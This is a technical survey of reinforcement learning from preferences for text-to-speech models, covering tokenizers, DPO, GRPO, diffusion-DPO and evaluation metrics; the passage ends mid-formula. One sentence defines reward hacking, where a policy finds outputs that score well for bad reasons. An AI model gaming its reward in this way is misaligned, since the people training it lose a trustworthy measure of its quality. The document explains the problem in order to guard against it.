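# Reinforcement learning from human preferences for speech generation

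## How speech models generate audio and how preference training works

Reinforcement learning from human preferences trains a generative model on judgements of which of two outputs is better. Researchers developed it for text models, where people compare two written answers to the same question. Since 2024 they have also applied it to text-to-speech (TTS) systems, which turn written text into speech and often imitate a voice from a short recording, and to models that converse by voice.

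A preference about speech can concern its content or its delivery. Content covers the words and, where a model composes its own replies, whether those replies are true, useful or harmful. Delivery covers pace, pitch, stress, pauses, emotion, accent and the cleanness of the sound. The user of a TTS system supplies the words, so preferences about its output concern only delivery, apart from the requirement that it read out the text it received. "Alignment" in the speech literature usually refers to delivery. *SpeechAlign* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024), for example, aims to fit speech to human preferences on quality, naturalness and expressiveness. Alignment in this sense does not imply safety, since a well-aligned TTS model can still read a fraudster's script in a pleasant voice.

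The field is young. Liu, Sisman and Li (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning for Emotional Text-to-Speech Synthesis with Improved Emotion Discriminability*, trained a TTS system against a speech emotion recogniser because listeners often could not tell which emotion a synthetic voice was meant to express. To their knowledge, this was the first use of reinforcement learning in emotional TTS. Preference training of models that generate speech as a sequence of codes began in 2024 with SpeechAlign. That year Winata, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*, found only a handful of speech papers. Broukhim, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Based Learning in Audio Applications*, reviewed about 500 papers from a March 2025 search and found 30 that applied preference learning to any kind of audio, including music and emotion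 recognition. Their count is probably low because they left "speech" out of their search terms and kept only the most cited preprints.

### From text to sound

Many current TTS systems divide the work among a language model, an acoustic model and a vocoder. Alibaba's CosyVoice 2 is a well-documented example. Suppose a user gives it a three-second recording of a woman's voice, a transcript of that recording, and a new sentence for the same voice to speak: "I thought you were coming on Thursday."

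The recording first has to be converted into tokens that a language model can process. In *CosyVoice 2*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2024) built a speech tokenizer by adding a bottleneck to a speech recogniser. At each time step, the bottleneck reduces the network's internal representation to a few numbers and rounds each one to a small integer. The later layers must recognise the words from these integers alone. Each combination of integers is a speech token, which stands for a short slice of audio. CosyVoice 2 has 6,561 possible tokens and uses 25 per second, so the three-second recording becomes 75 tokens.

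Because the tokenizer was trained to recognise words, its tokens keep whatever helps to identify them, but training did much less to preserve other information in the speech. *CosyVoice 3* (2025) therefore also trains its tokenizer to identify the language, emotion, speaker and background sounds. Preference training of the language model can change only what the tokens record, so the choice of tokenizer limits its effects.

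The number of tokens per second is a poor guide to how much of the speech the tokens preserve. In *The Evolving Bottleneck in Speech Generation*, a retrospective by Alibaba engineers on their company's own systems, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate the most information the tokens can carry as $r \log_2 K$ bits per second, where $r$ is the token rate and $K$ the number of possible tokens. For CosyVoice 2 and 3, this limit is about 317 bits per second. The newer system that Xiang, Wen and colleagues (2026) present in *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* halves the rate to 12.5 tokens per second. At that rate, with the old set of 6,561 possible tokens, the share of Chinese characters that a speech recogniser got wrong in the output rose from 1.45% to 2.59%. With 59,049 possible tokens, it fell to 1.23%, even though the limit was only about 198 bits per second.

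Next comes the language model. CosyVoice 2 starts from Qwen2.5-0.5B, a text model with half a billion parameters. Its input is the transcript of the recording, the new sentence, and then the 75 speech tokens, which the system presents as though the model had already generated them. The model continues from there, one token at a time, until it produces an end marker. In symbols, it assigns a probability to a whole token sequence $y$ given the input $x$ (the text and the voice sample):

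$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at step $t$, $y_{<t}$ is all the tokens before it, and $\theta$ is the model's parameters. In reinforcement learning, such a probability distribution over outputs is called a policy. The system samples each token at random from the distribution, so a second run on the same sentence gives a different reading.

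An acoustic model then turns the tokens into a mel spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has in each frequency band at each moment, with the bands spaced roughly as human hearing spaces them. CosyVoice 2 does this by flow matching. During training, the developers take a real spectrogram $X_1$ and a block of random noise $X_0$ and blend them,

$$X_t = (1-t)\,X_0 + t\,X_1, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1,$$

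and a network learns to predict the direction from noise to speech, $X_1 - X_0$, given the blend, the time $t$, the speech tokens, the reference spectrogram and a speaker embedding (a list of numbers that characterises a voice). To generate, the system starts from pure noise and takes ten small steps in the predicted direction. A vocoder, the last component, converts the finished spectrogram into a waveform that a loudspeaker can play.

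According to *Word-Level Emotional Expression Control in Zero-Shot Text-to-Speech Synthesis* (2025), the language model in CosyVoice 2 handles content, emotional expression and duration, while the acoustic model, which uses flow matching, mainly sets speaker identity. A developer would therefore train the language model to get livelier intonation and the acoustic model to get a closer vocal likeness. Du and colleagues removed the speaker embedding from the language model's input after they found that it also carried information about language and manner of speaking, which harmed the prosody (the pitch, rhythm, stress and pauses of speech). This helped separate the two models' roles, but the separation is incomplete because the language model still picks up accent and emotion from the 75 tokens of the sample.

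This pipeline remains in use. *TTSonic* (2026) initializes its acoustic model from CosyVoice 3's and then trains it with reinforcement learning. Other recent designs separate the components less sharply. In Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS, the language model still predicts tokens, but the acoustic model works from the language model's continuous internal states, which contain more information than the tokens. *Voxtral TTS* (2026) runs a small flow-matching network at each language model step to produce that step's acoustic codes. *VoxMel TTS Technical Report* (2026) uses no discrete tokens and generates a coarse spectrogram one piece after another.

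Other systems, including Voicebox, E2 TTS and F5-TTS, have no left-to-right stage. They generate the whole utterance at once, by flow matching or by diffusion, a related method that also turns noise into data in steps. E2 TTS and F5-TTS pad the input text with filler symbols to match the length of the speech, which a duration predictor or the user sets beforehand. The network then refines every moment of the spectrogram in parallel. These systems lose nothing to rounding, and Xiang and colleagues credit them with high fidelity, but it is hard to start playback before the whole utterance is ready. They also don't assign a probability to each token in turn, which matters for preference training because the standard algorithms use ratios of those probabilities.

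### What next-token training leaves out

The speech language model learns from recordings. For each recording the training procedure minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

which is small when the model gives high probability to each token that the real speaker produced. The model always receives the true preceding tokens as input, whatever it would have generated itself. *FunAudioLLM* (2024) describes this scheme, known as teacher forcing, for the first CosyVoice.

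A sentence can be read correctly in many ways. "I thought you were coming on Thursday" is a mild reproach with the stress on "thought", a correction with the stress on "Thursday", and small talk with no particular stress. A corpus usually contains one recording of any given sentence. From a large corpus, the model learns the range of ways people read, including bored and hurried readings, but the loss doesn't measure which of them listeners prefer. The loss also weighs every token equally, even though one wrong token in the middle of a name can spoil a sentence for a listener, while a dozen changed tokens that lengthen a pause may go unnoticed.

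More training data narrows the gap, but it is unclear whether it can close it. Chen and colleagues report large gains as the data for training speech generation on CosyVoice 3's tokens grew from 3,000 to 170,000 hours, and a flattening curve for the full system at one million hours. They acknowledge that the one-million-hour result does not come from a matched experiment, so the curve suggests a need for further training after the imitation stage but does not prove it. *CosyVoice 3* describes the aim of that further training as overcoming the limits of the training data.

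Comparisons suit this kind of task because they do not require a correct answer. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online textbook on text models, that the chosen answer in a preference pair is only better than the alternative, and that both may be correct. People also compare two outputs more consistently than they score one on an absolute scale, as Broukhim and colleagues note from earlier research. In speech generation, nobody can judge a list of token numbers, so listeners judge the audio that the rest of the pipeline makes from them, and training then applies that judgment to the tokens.

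### Learning from comparisons

The usual starting point is a formula for how preferences arise, the Bradley–Terry model. It supposes that every output $y$ for an input $x$ has a hidden score, the reward $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of someone preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends on the difference between the scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

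When two outputs have equal rewards, a listener has a 50% chance of preferring either one. The chance of preferring the output with the higher reward is 73% when the rewards differ by 1 and 88% when they differ by 2. Adding the same amount to both rewards changes nothing, because only the difference matters. The model puts all outputs on a single scale, which is a strong assumption for speech. If half the listeners prefer a lively reading and half prefer a calm one, the two readings get equal rewards, just as they would if no listener had a preference.

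The rewards are unknown, so developers train a network, the reward model $r_\phi$, to estimate them from preference pairs. In each pair, $y_w$ is the chosen output and $y_l$ is the rejected one. Training minimises the average of $-\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$ over the pairs, which pushes the score of the chosen output above that of the rejected one.

With a reward in hand, the next step is to change the policy so that it earns more. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the standard objective as

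$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's outputs. In the second, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's own outputs. It is zero when the two models have identical output distributions and grows as the distributions move apart. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this difference.

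The penalty is there because the reward model is reliable only on outputs like those it learned from. A policy free to wander will find outputs that score well for bad reasons, a failure known as reward hacking. The penalty also preserves variety, which matters for a voice that should not read every sentence in the same tune. The objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

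where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. The best policy, in other words, is the old model with its outputs reweighted. Of two readings that the old model found equally likely, one with a reward higher by $\beta$ becomes about 2.7 times as likely as the other. A reading to which the old model gave almost no probability will stay rare unless its reward is enormous.

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, since it sums over every possible output. Direct preference optimization (DPO) gets round this. Rafailov and colleagues solved the equation above for the reward, which gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$, and put the result into the Bradley–Terry formula. Both outputs in a pair share the same $x$, so the unknown term cancels in the subtraction. What remains is a loss that needs no separate reward model:

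$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Training raises the probability of the chosen output relative to the rejected one, with the reference model as the baseline for both. Pairs that the model still ranks incorrectly have the most influence, and pairs that it ranks correctly by a wide margin have little. A simpler version without this weighting could make a text model degenerate. The loss depends only on the gap between the terms for the two outputs, so it can fall even while both outputs become less likely.

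In their tests on controlling sentiment, summarising and dialogue, with text models of up to six billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as the older method of reward model plus reinforcement learning. It is also far simpler to run, because it works from a fixed set of pairs. This is also a weakness, because the pairs ideally come from the model being trained (on-policy data), and a fixed set becomes less representative of the model's output as the model changes. Lambert calls on-policy data particularly important for text models, though he adds that the need for it is not well documented.

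### PPO and GRPO

Reinforcement learning proper keeps generating new outputs and scoring them as training goes on. The standard algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* for simulated robots and video games. Applied to tokens, it compares the current policy with the slightly older version that generated the output:

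$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\theta_{\mathrm{old}}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}, \qquad
L^{\mathrm{CLIP}} = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\Big]$$

The ratio $\rho_t$ is above 1 if the token has become more likely since then. The advantage $\hat{A}_t$ estimates how much better the outcome after that token was than expected. The clip function holds the ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, raising the probability of a token with a positive advantage by more than 20% doesn't improve the objective further, and neither does lowering the probability of a token with a negative advantage by more than 20%. This keeps each update small. On seven simulated robotics tasks, Schulman and colleagues measured an average score of 0.82 with clipping at 0.2 and −0.39 with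 no limit, on a scale where a random policy scores 0. The best KL penalty they tried scored 0.74.

To know what to expect, PPO trains a second network, the value function, alongside the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning in text models, objects that this network is typically about as large as the policy, and that it is hard to train when the reward arrives only at the last token. Its alternative, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), drops the value function. For each input the old policy generates a group of $G$ outputs, a reward function scores them as $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and the group itself supplies the baseline:

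$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose the model reads the Thursday sentence four times and the readings score 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5. The mean is 0.7 and the standard deviation about 0.14, so the advantages are about 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The full objective puts them into PPO's clipped formula, averages over the tokens of each output and then over the group, and subtracts the KL penalty:

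$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\Big\{\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\hat{A}_i\big) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big]\Big\}\right]$$

where $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in output $i$, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the ratio for its token $t$.

Two properties of the group-relative advantage matter for speech. Every token of an output receives the same advantage, so if a voice stumbles on one word, the tokens of the words it spoke well are penalized equally. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the size of the differences between scores. Scores of 0.702, 0.700, 0.700 and 0.698 produce the same advantages as the scores above, even though listeners may not be able to tell those readings apart. This does little harm in mathematics, where an answer is right or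 wrong. GRPO with 64 outputs per question raised DeepSeekMath's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 82.9% to 88.2%.

These formulas don't require human listeners. The reward can come from people who listened (a listener preference), from an automatic measurement such as a recogniser's error rate (a computed reward), or from a model that predicts what listeners would prefer (a learned judge). DPO needs only a rule for which of two outputs to mark as chosen. Much of the work described as learning from human preferences has no listener in the training loop. SpeechAlign, for example, marked tokens from real recordings as chosen and the model's own tokens as rejected.

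### How researchers measure the result

Whether the speech contains the right words is the easiest thing to check. A speech recogniser transcribes the generated audio, and the word error rate (WER) compares the transcript with the input text:

$$\mathrm{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

where $S$, $D$ and $I$ count the substituted, deleted and inserted words and $N$ is the number of words in the text. If the recogniser hears "Tuesday" for "Thursday" in the seven-word example, the WER is one seventh, or 14%. The character error rate (CER) does the same with characters and is the usual choice for Chinese. Usage is loose: Chen and colleagues point out that the same figure of 6.83% for the same system appears as a WER in one report and as a CER in another. Both rates include the recogniser's own mistakes, and neither registers a flat or misplaced intonation that leaves the words intelligible.

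Speaker similarity (SIM) measures how closely the generated voice matches the target voice. A speaker-verification network turns each recording into an embedding, and SIM is the cosine of the angle between the embeddings of the generated and reference speech. A value of 1, which some papers write as 100, means that the embeddings point in the same direction. The score depends on the network used. Chen and colleagues do not attribute differences between scores from separate papers to the models, because the recognisers, speaker networks and test sets also changed.

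The traditional measure of overall quality is the mean opinion score (MOS), the average of listeners' ratings, usually from 1 to 5. Listening tests are slow and expensive, so researchers often use a neural network to predict MOS instead. UTMOS was trained on listeners' ratings of synthetic speech, and DNSMOS on ratings of recordings processed by noise-suppression software. NISQA estimates speech quality without a clean recording for comparison. Xiang and colleagues write that DNSMOS scores correlate highly with human perception. They use DNSMOS both as part of the training reward and to measure audio quality in evaluation, so a gain in DNSMOS is weaker evidence than a gain on a measure that was not part of the reward. Measures can also disagree. Broukhim and colleagues observe that a system may have a low WER and still sound robotic.

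A side-by-side test returns to the comparison that preference training starts from. Listeners hear two versions of the same sentence, ideally without knowing which system made which, and pick one or declare a tie. The result is a share of wins, ties and losses. Public leaderboards such as the one run by Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking company, collect many blind comparisons of this kind and turn them into an Elo rating, a scale that comes from chess. On the usual form of that scale, the expected share of wins for system A against system B is

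$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the ratings. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of comparisons. The formula is the Bradley–Terry model in different units, with one score for each system in place of one for each output.

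## What changes in the algorithms when the output is speech

DPO and GRPO use the same formulas for speech tokens as for text tokens, but the effects differ. Listeners judge the sound rather than the tokens the policy produces, and a sentence takes many more tokens as speech than as text. Some speech models have no token probabilities. We can use algebra to work out what several of these differences imply before training a model.

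### Which component learns

In a token-based system, developers usually train the language model and freeze the acoustic model and the vocoder. Let $F$ stand for the frozen acoustic model, $z$ for the random noise it starts from, and $V$ for the vocoder. A listener hears the audio $V(F(y,z))$ and gives it a score $R$. The reward for the token sequence $y$ is then the average score over the noise,

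$$r(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_z\big[R\big(x, V(F(y,z))\big)\big],$$

and reinforcement learning follows the gradient

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[r(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

The acoustic model and vocoder affect training only through the reward $r$, so gradients don't have to pass through them. This helps because rounding to discrete tokens blocks those gradients, as *JoyVoice* (2025), a paper from the Chinese retailer JD.com on synthesising conversations, explains.

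The drawback is that training rewards or penalizes the tokens for everything in the audio. If the vocoder adds a click to one of two readings, the listener rejects that reading, and training makes its tokens less likely even though nothing was wrong with them. Nobody can hear the tokens separately to catch the mistake. Faults that the frozen stages add to every output do less harm because they affect both readings in a comparison.

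*Differentiable Reward Optimization for LLM based TTS system* (Gao, Du and Zhang, 2025) describes two further practical obstacles. Running the acoustic model and vocoder on every sample takes a lot of computing power. Different token sequences for the same text and voice also tend to sound very similar, so the choice between them is often close to random.

The acoustic model in both Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS and the main version of JoyVoice takes the language model's internal states as input. The token probability therefore doesn't capture everything the language model contributes to the sound. A preference update also changes those internal states, so the same tokens can sound different afterwards.

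### Length and the decision to stop

Ten seconds of speech at 25 tokens per second is 250 tokens. The text of the same passage might take about 35. Suppose that training raises the log-probability of every token in the chosen output by 0.01 relative to the reference model, and lowers that of every token in the rejected output by 0.01. The log-probability of a sequence is the sum over its tokens, so the same small change per token has a much larger total effect on speech:

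| | Text | Speech |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in each output | 35 | 250 |
| Change in total log-probability | ±0.35 | ±2.5 |
| DPO margin with $\beta = 0.1$ | 0.07 | 0.5 |
| DPO loss (0.693 before training) | 0.659 | 0.474 |
| Weight of the pair in the gradient (0.5 before training) | 0.48 | 0.38 |

The chosen speech sequence is now about 12 times as likely as under the reference model ($e^{2.5}$), while the chosen text is only 1.4 times as likely. DPO's updates also shrink sooner on speech. For the text pair to reach a margin of 0.5, the log-probability of each token would have to change by about 0.07. In real training the changes are not spread evenly across tokens, but their sum still grows with length, so a value of $\beta$ from a text recipe has a different effect on speech. Experiments are needed to show how much the choice of $\beta$ matters in practice.

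Unequal lengths cause a separate problem. Suppose the rejected reading contains a two-second pause and therefore has 300 tokens against 250. With the same change per token, it contributes 3.0 to the gap in log-probability and the chosen reading only 2.5. If long readings are usually the rejected ones, training can widen the gap cheaply by making slow speech less likely in general. Length normalisation divides each sum by its own number of tokens:

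$$m = \beta\left[\frac{1}{|y_w|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \frac{1}{|y_l|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]$$

Text and speech now get the same margin in the example, 0.002, and $\beta$ would have to be 25 to bring it back to 0.5. The normalised loss is a sensible heuristic, but it lacks DPO's original theoretical guarantee. DPO follows from an objective that concerns the probability of whole outputs, and the normalised loss no longer solves that objective.

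GRPO's usual formula already divides by output length, so each token of a long failure gets a weaker correction than each token of a short one. For example, if an output of 250 tokens has an advantage of −1, each token contributes −0.004. If the voice stutters and the output runs to 500 tokens with the same advantage, each token contributes only −0.002.

A speech language model stops by producing the end marker, so $y$ must include the marker and the product must include its probability. Suppose a rejected reading of "I thought you were coming on Thursday" breaks off after "on". Its only mistake is the end marker. If the training code leaves the marker out, the loss lowers the probability of the correct tokens before it and never directly penalizes the early stop. A reading can also go on babbling after "Thursday". If the chosen output lacks the end marker, training can make that particular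 babble less likely without making the model more likely to stop.

Even a small chance of stopping too early at each step adds up over a long sequence. At 0.1% per step, a model would cut off 22% of 250-token outputs, but only 3.4% of 35-token outputs.

### Preference pairs for diffusion and flow matching

Computing the probability of an output from a diffusion or flow-matching model is not feasible, because it requires adding up all the paths from noise that could have led to that output. Diffusion-DPO, first developed for images, replaces the probability with a quantity that is easy to compute.

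*Tango 2* (Majumder, Hung and colleagues, 2024) derives a DPO loss for a model that generates sound effects from written descriptions. It defines the reward over the whole path from noise to sound, so DPO's margin becomes an average over paths. This average sits inside the function $-\log\sigma$, which is convex. By Jensen's inequality, moving the average outside gives an upper bound on the loss, and training minimises that bound. Sampling the paths still takes a lot of computation, so the derivation substitutes the forward process, which adds noise to the finished sound. Each step has a Gaussian distribution, and the logarithm of the ratio of two Gaussians with equal variance is a difference of squared errors, so the loss reduces to a comparison of denoising errors.

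Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EMPDPO*, use this form for speech:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{diff}} = -\mathbb{E}\log\sigma\Big(-\beta\big[(E^w_\theta - E^w_{\mathrm{ref}}) - (E^l_\theta - E^l_{\mathrm{ref}})\big]\Big), \qquad E_\theta = \|v_\theta(z_t,t,c) - v\|^2$$

Here $z_t$ is compressed audio mixed with noise, $c$ is the text and the voice sample, and $v$ is the true direction between speech and noise. The superscripts $w$ and $l$ mark the chosen and the rejected audio. The loss uses a lower error in place of a higher probability. It falls when the model gets better than the reference at denoising the chosen audio, or worse than the reference at denoising the rejected audio.

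Diffusion-DPO is less exact than DPO because it minimises a bound on the loss and computes it on paths that the model might not take. Settings such as $\beta$ also don't transfer between papers. Tango 2 used a $\beta$ of 2,000 and EmpDPO used 0.1, but these values aren't directly comparable because the Tango 2 loss also contains the number of diffusion steps and a weight for the noise level.

EmpDPO adds emphasis control to a multilingual TTS model that had never been trained on emphasis labels. Users put markers around the word they want stressed. An existing emphasis detector, which scores every word in a recording, labelled 711 hours of speech for ordinary fine-tuning, and its scores were then used to select preference pairs. For each text, the fine-tuned model produced five readings with the markers and three without. For a single target word, the ranking score was $\delta + 0.3\rho$,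 where $\delta$ is the rise in that word's detector score over the unmarked readings and $\rho$ is the share of other words that scored below it. The second term discourages the model from stressing every word. The best and worst readings formed a pair if the best showed a clear rise in detector score and both passed checks on errors, voice and sound quality. This produced 5,171 pairs in six languages.

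DPO raised the average $\delta$ from 0.069 to 0.136, whereas another 10,000 steps of ordinary fine-tuning left it at 0.069. Fish Audio S2, a public system with an emphasis tag, scored slightly lower than the DPO model, at 0.129. Because the detector used to measure $\delta$ had also selected the pairs, these figures mainly show that the optimisation worked. Ratings from 364 native speakers of the six languages are better evidence. On a five-point scale, the emphasis rating rose from 3.15 before DPO to 3.56 after it, while naturalness was almost unchanged, going from 3.52 to 3.47. Fish Audio S2 scored 3.25 for emphasis and 2.90 for naturalness.

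Without an extra term, training failed. After about 2,000 steps, the denoising errors on both chosen and rejected audio exploded, and the final model could not produce intelligible speech. Chen, Wang and colleagues suspect that the loss constrains only the difference between the errors, so both can grow together. DPO on text has the same weakness in principle. Their remedy, which they call replay, adds the original denoising loss on other audio. The output stayed normal when that audio was real speech. Using the model's own chosen samples instead produced equally strong emphasis, but the speech was 5.7 decibels louder and its NISQA score fell from 4.42 to 3.74.

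### Reinforcement learning over denoising steps

Reinforcement learning needs a probability for each action. A diffusion model supplies one if it draws the result of each denoising step from a Gaussian. *DLPO* (2024), short for diffusion loss-guided policy optimization, applied this idea to TTS. As Winata and colleagues describe the method, it subtracts the model's ordinary training error from the reward:

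$$\alpha\, r(x_0, c) - \beta\,\big\|\tilde\epsilon(x_t,t) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)\big\|_2$$

The first term scores the finished audio $x_0$ for the text $c$. In the second term, $\tilde\epsilon$ is the noise in a partly denoised sample and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the model's estimate of that noise. Unlike a KL penalty, the second term keeps the model doing its original task of removing noise, much as replay does in EmpDPO.

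*Fine-Tuning Text-to-Speech Diffusion Models Using Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) tested DLPO alongside four algorithms from image generation (RWR, DDPO, DPOK and KLinR). It reports that DLPO improved speech quality while keeping the model close to its starting point. Despite the title, the training reward came from UTMOS, not people.

Flow matching needs one more change, since a standard flow-matching network outputs a single direction at each step, and a fixed output has no probability to raise or lower. Sun, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *F5R-TTS*, altered the last layer of F5-TTS so that it predicts a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$ for the direction. The pretraining loss becomes

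$$\frac{\big(\mu - (x_1 - x_0)\big)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \log\sigma,$$

where $x_1 - x_0$ is the true direction from noise to speech. With $\sigma$ fixed, this is the usual squared error. During reinforcement learning the system draws each direction from the Gaussian, and GRPO uses the probabilities of those draws. The reward was a weighted sum of $1 - \mathrm{WER}$ and speaker similarity.

On 2,020 Chinese test sentences, the error rate fell from 2.10% for ordinary F5-TTS to 1.48%, and speaker similarity rose from 0.698 to 0.730. Before reinforcement learning, the Gaussian version had an error rate of 2.01% and a similarity of 0.689, so the gain came almost entirely from GRPO. On tongue twisters and repetitive texts, the error rate fell by a smaller proportion, from 11.30% to 10.63%. Sun and colleagues evaluated the model with a different recogniser and speaker network from those used for the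 reward, which makes it less likely that the model had only adapted to one recogniser. When they trained a second set of models on other data, error rates again fell and similarity rose.

*FlowTTS-GRPO* (2026) formulates the same kind of training as a Markov decision process, the standard way to describe a sequence of choices in reinforcement learning. The state is the text, the voice and the unfinished spectrogram, and the action is the predicted direction. The reward is zero at every step except the last, so all the steps are trained on that one final reward, as in token models.

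### Training the duration alone

F5-TTS and similar systems fix the total length of the speech before generating it, so training the flow-matching network cannot correct a badly chosen length. If every candidate in a GRPO group has two seconds for a sentence that needs three, they all sound rushed, and subtracting the group's average reward removes this shared fault from the advantages.

*DMOSpeech 2* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train the network that predicts the duration of the speech. Its predecessor, DMOSpeech, generates speech in four steps and learns directly from a recogniser and a speaker-verification model, which send gradients back through the spectrogram. Those gradients improve the generator but do not reach the duration predictor, which is a separate network. Choosing a length is a single decision with a probability, so the standard reinforcement learning algorithms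 apply to it whatever kind of generator follows.

*FlexSpeech* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applied DPO to a more detailed duration model. The model predicts how many spectrogram frames each speech sound should last, one sound after another, so it has ordinary token probabilities. The acoustic model stays frozen. People chose between pairs of readings based on naturalness, odd pauses and prosody, at about 60 pairs per hour. DPO lowered the error rate from 2.94% to 1.86% on English and from 2.54% to 1.20% on Chinese. Listeners' ratings of similarity in voice and prosody rose by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale.

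Fifty preference pairs worked about as well as 1,000, so less than an hour of annotation was enough. One plausible reason is that the policy controls only timing, so little else affects which sample an annotator prefers. The listening tests were small, with 15 samples from each test set and at least ten listeners per sample.

### Rewards computed from tokens

Gao and colleagues avoid the acoustic model and vocoder altogether. Their method, differentiable reward optimization (DiffRO), trains a speech recogniser that takes speech tokens as input. The reward is the log-probability that this recogniser assigns to the correct text $x$:

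$$R(x) = \log P_{\mathrm{rec}}(x \mid \tilde y)$$

The language model samples the tokens $\tilde y$ with Gumbel-Softmax, which adds random noise from a Gumbel distribution to all the log-probabilities and selects the token with the largest result. This selection has no useful gradient, so the method uses the selected token in the forward pass and the gradient of a smooth approximation in the backward pass. The language model can then learn directly from the recogniser, without preference pairs or PPO. *Explore the Reinforcement Learning for the LLM based ASR and TTS system* (2025) gives the same two steps in compact form. Alibaba also used the method in *CosyVoice 3*.

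On a version of CosyVoice 2 fine-tuned to five speakers, DiffRO reduced the English error rate from 4.26% to 2.57%. DPO reduced it to 3.28%, using pairs selected by error rate and speaker similarity from five readings of each text. On difficult Chinese texts, DiffRO reduced the error rate from 7.90% to 5.83%, and DPO reduced it to 6.74%. Applied to the original CosyVoice 2, DiffRO reduced the error rate on ordinary Chinese from 1.56% to 0.78%.

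DiffRO assumes that the tokens contain what the reward measures and that the later stages preserve it in the audio. Both assumptions hold reasonably well for the words. On Chinese recordings, the token-based recogniser had an error rate of 7.70%, against 7.59% for a recogniser that heard the audio. The gap was wider on English, at 11.3% against 8.67%.

The second assumption fails for sound quality. Gao and colleagues trained the language model towards a predicted MOS of 2 (poor). The reward model's average score for the tokens dropped to 2.20, but DNSMOS rated the finished audio at 3.77, close to the 3.84 of the untrained system. When the team converted the audio back into tokens, the reward model scored it at 3.47, so disagreement between the two scoring models does not fully explain the gap. The acoustic model and vocoder had learned from clean recordings and removed much of the noise encoded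 in the tokens. Similarly, age and gender were hard to control because CosyVoice 2 adds the speaker's identity in the acoustic model.

An emotion reward worked better: accuracy on sad Chinese speech rose from 52% to 76%, and the model learned to add laughter, sobs and breaths. However, the same classifier measured this accuracy and labelled the reward model's training data, so the gain may partly reflect its biases.

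### Credit for part of an utterance

Ordinary DPO, like GRPO, applies one judgement to the whole utterance, even if the voice mispronounced only one name. *Fine-grained Preference Optimization Improves Zero-shot Text-to-Speech* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, FPO, that marks the faulty segment and trains only on it. For a mispronunciation, an abnormal silence or an unnatural pause, FPO marks only the affected tokens. When the model repeats itself or leaves words out, the rest of the utterance often goes wrong too, so FPO marks everything from the first error onwards.

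To confine the training to marked tokens, the marks have to go inside the margin. With $I_i = 1$ for a marked token and 0 otherwise, the margin is

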